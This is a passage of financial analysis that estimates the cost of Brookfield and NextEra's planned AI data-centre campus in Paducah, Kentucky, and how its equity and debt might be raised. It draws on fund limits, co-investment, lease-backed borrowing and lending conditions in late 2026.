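The announced $100 billion includes NextEra's power plants, so $90 billion is a reasonable high estimate for the cost of the campus. The low estimate, $40 billion, is within the range estimated earlier for the buildings alone. It also matches the cost per gigawatt at Drax, where the budget appears to include chips.

Brush and colleagues put the cost of SB Energy's 10-gigawatt Ohio campus at $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Paducah would cost $60 billion for its 1.2 gigawatts of compute capacity or $90 billion for its full 1.8 gigawatts. This makes the upper case more plausible, although a headline figure for an unfinished campus is weak evidence.

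The AI fund would put only part of its money into any one campus. Rashid told analysts that co-investment allows Brookfield to pursue the largest deals "without overconcentrating the fund". Private funds often limit any one investment to 15% to 25% of their commitments. The table assumes 20%, or $2 billion from a fund that has reached its $10 billion target.

| Campus cost | Equity share | Equity needed | From the AI fund | From other investors | Other investors' money per dollar from the fund |
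|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 20% | $8 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | $3.00 |
| $40 billion | 30% | $12 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | $5.00 |
| $90 billion | 20% | $18 billion | $2 billion | $16 billion | $8.00 |
| $90 billion | 30% | $27 billion | $2 billion | $25 billion | $12.50 |

If Brookfield had no other source of equity, the campus would need four-fifths of a fully raised fund in the cheapest case and more than the whole fund in the other three. With only the $5 billion committed by June, a 20% limit would cap the fund's contribution at $1 billion.

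If the flagship infrastructure fund also put in 20% of its commitments, it would add $5.2 billion. The two funds together would then come within $1 billion of the $8 billion needed in the cheapest case, but would still be almost $20 billion short in the most expensive case. However, the flagship fund's managers might not want so much of its money in a new development.

Co-investors would then have to fill the gap. Teskey said that letting Brookfield's largest clients co-invest in big deals "drives very significant fund commitments across our business". A client might commit more to Brookfield's ordinary funds to get access to projects like Paducah, so Brookfield can benefit from a project that is much too large for its AI fund.

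The equity share could also turn out higher than 30%. By earlier estimates, a 15-year lease of the buildings without computers, at the rent Hut 8's tenant pays in Texas, would support about $17 billion of debt. If those buildings cost $40 billion, the owners would have to provide the other $23 billion as equity, more than half the total. To borrow 70% or 80% of the cost, they would need cheaper buildings or a tenant that pays considerably more.

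A first phase would be much easier to finance. If equity covered 30% of the cost, the fund's $1 billion would support about $3.3 billion of construction. At TeraWulf's cost of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, that would pay for buildings with roughly 280 to 330 megawatts of compute capacity. They would draw about 420 to 500 megawatts if their ratio of power to compute capacity matched the full campus's. The Energy Department expects the existing power lines to support a little more than that, so the fund's current commitments might be enough to start the Paducah project before NextEra upgrades the lines.

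### Lending conditions in late 2026

Money for data centres still appeared plentiful in August. When an analyst asked whether credit markets were deep enough to finance the proposed AI projects, Teskey said "Absolutely" and added that Brookfield was borrowing record amounts at attractive rates. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, said markets were signalling that "there's lots of capital available". Both run companies that earn money from these deals, so they had reason to sound confident.

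The manager's own borrowing is firmer evidence. In the second quarter, Brookfield Asset Management borrowed $550 million for five years at 4.83% and $450 million for ten years at 5.30%. An established company with steady fee income backs those loans. A new campus in Kentucky would probably have to pay a higher rate, so the 6% used in the earlier examples may be too low. At 8%, a 15-year lease would support about $15 billion of debt instead of $17 billion, and the owners would have to provide another $2 billion.

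Rashid's earlier warning that capital might run short is hard to reconcile with Teskey's answer. If regulators or lenders acted on the Federal Reserve's concern about resale guarantees for chips, loans for computers would probably become more expensive before loans for buildings with creditworthy tenants did.

Brookfield also has to compete for investors. Rashid acknowledged that several other AI funds had opened since Brookfield launched its own. He argued that Brookfield's experience in energy set it apart, and that on-site power and computing, which he expects to take 60% of the capital over the next ten years, attract fewer rivals than data centres do. This strategy is sensible for the fund but less helpful for Paducah, because NextEra would own the main power plants there and Brookfield's largest role would be in data centres, where it faces more rivals.

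Paducah also has no announced tenant to reassure lenders. In its August results, Brookfield still described a "plan to develop" the campus. It announced no loan, signed land lease or final contract with NextEra in those results or on the call with analysts. NextEra had announced no final contract by late October, though the partners could have signed agreements without publicising them. Brookfield could also pay for design and early site work with equity alone, so the start of construction would not by itself show that lenders had committed money.
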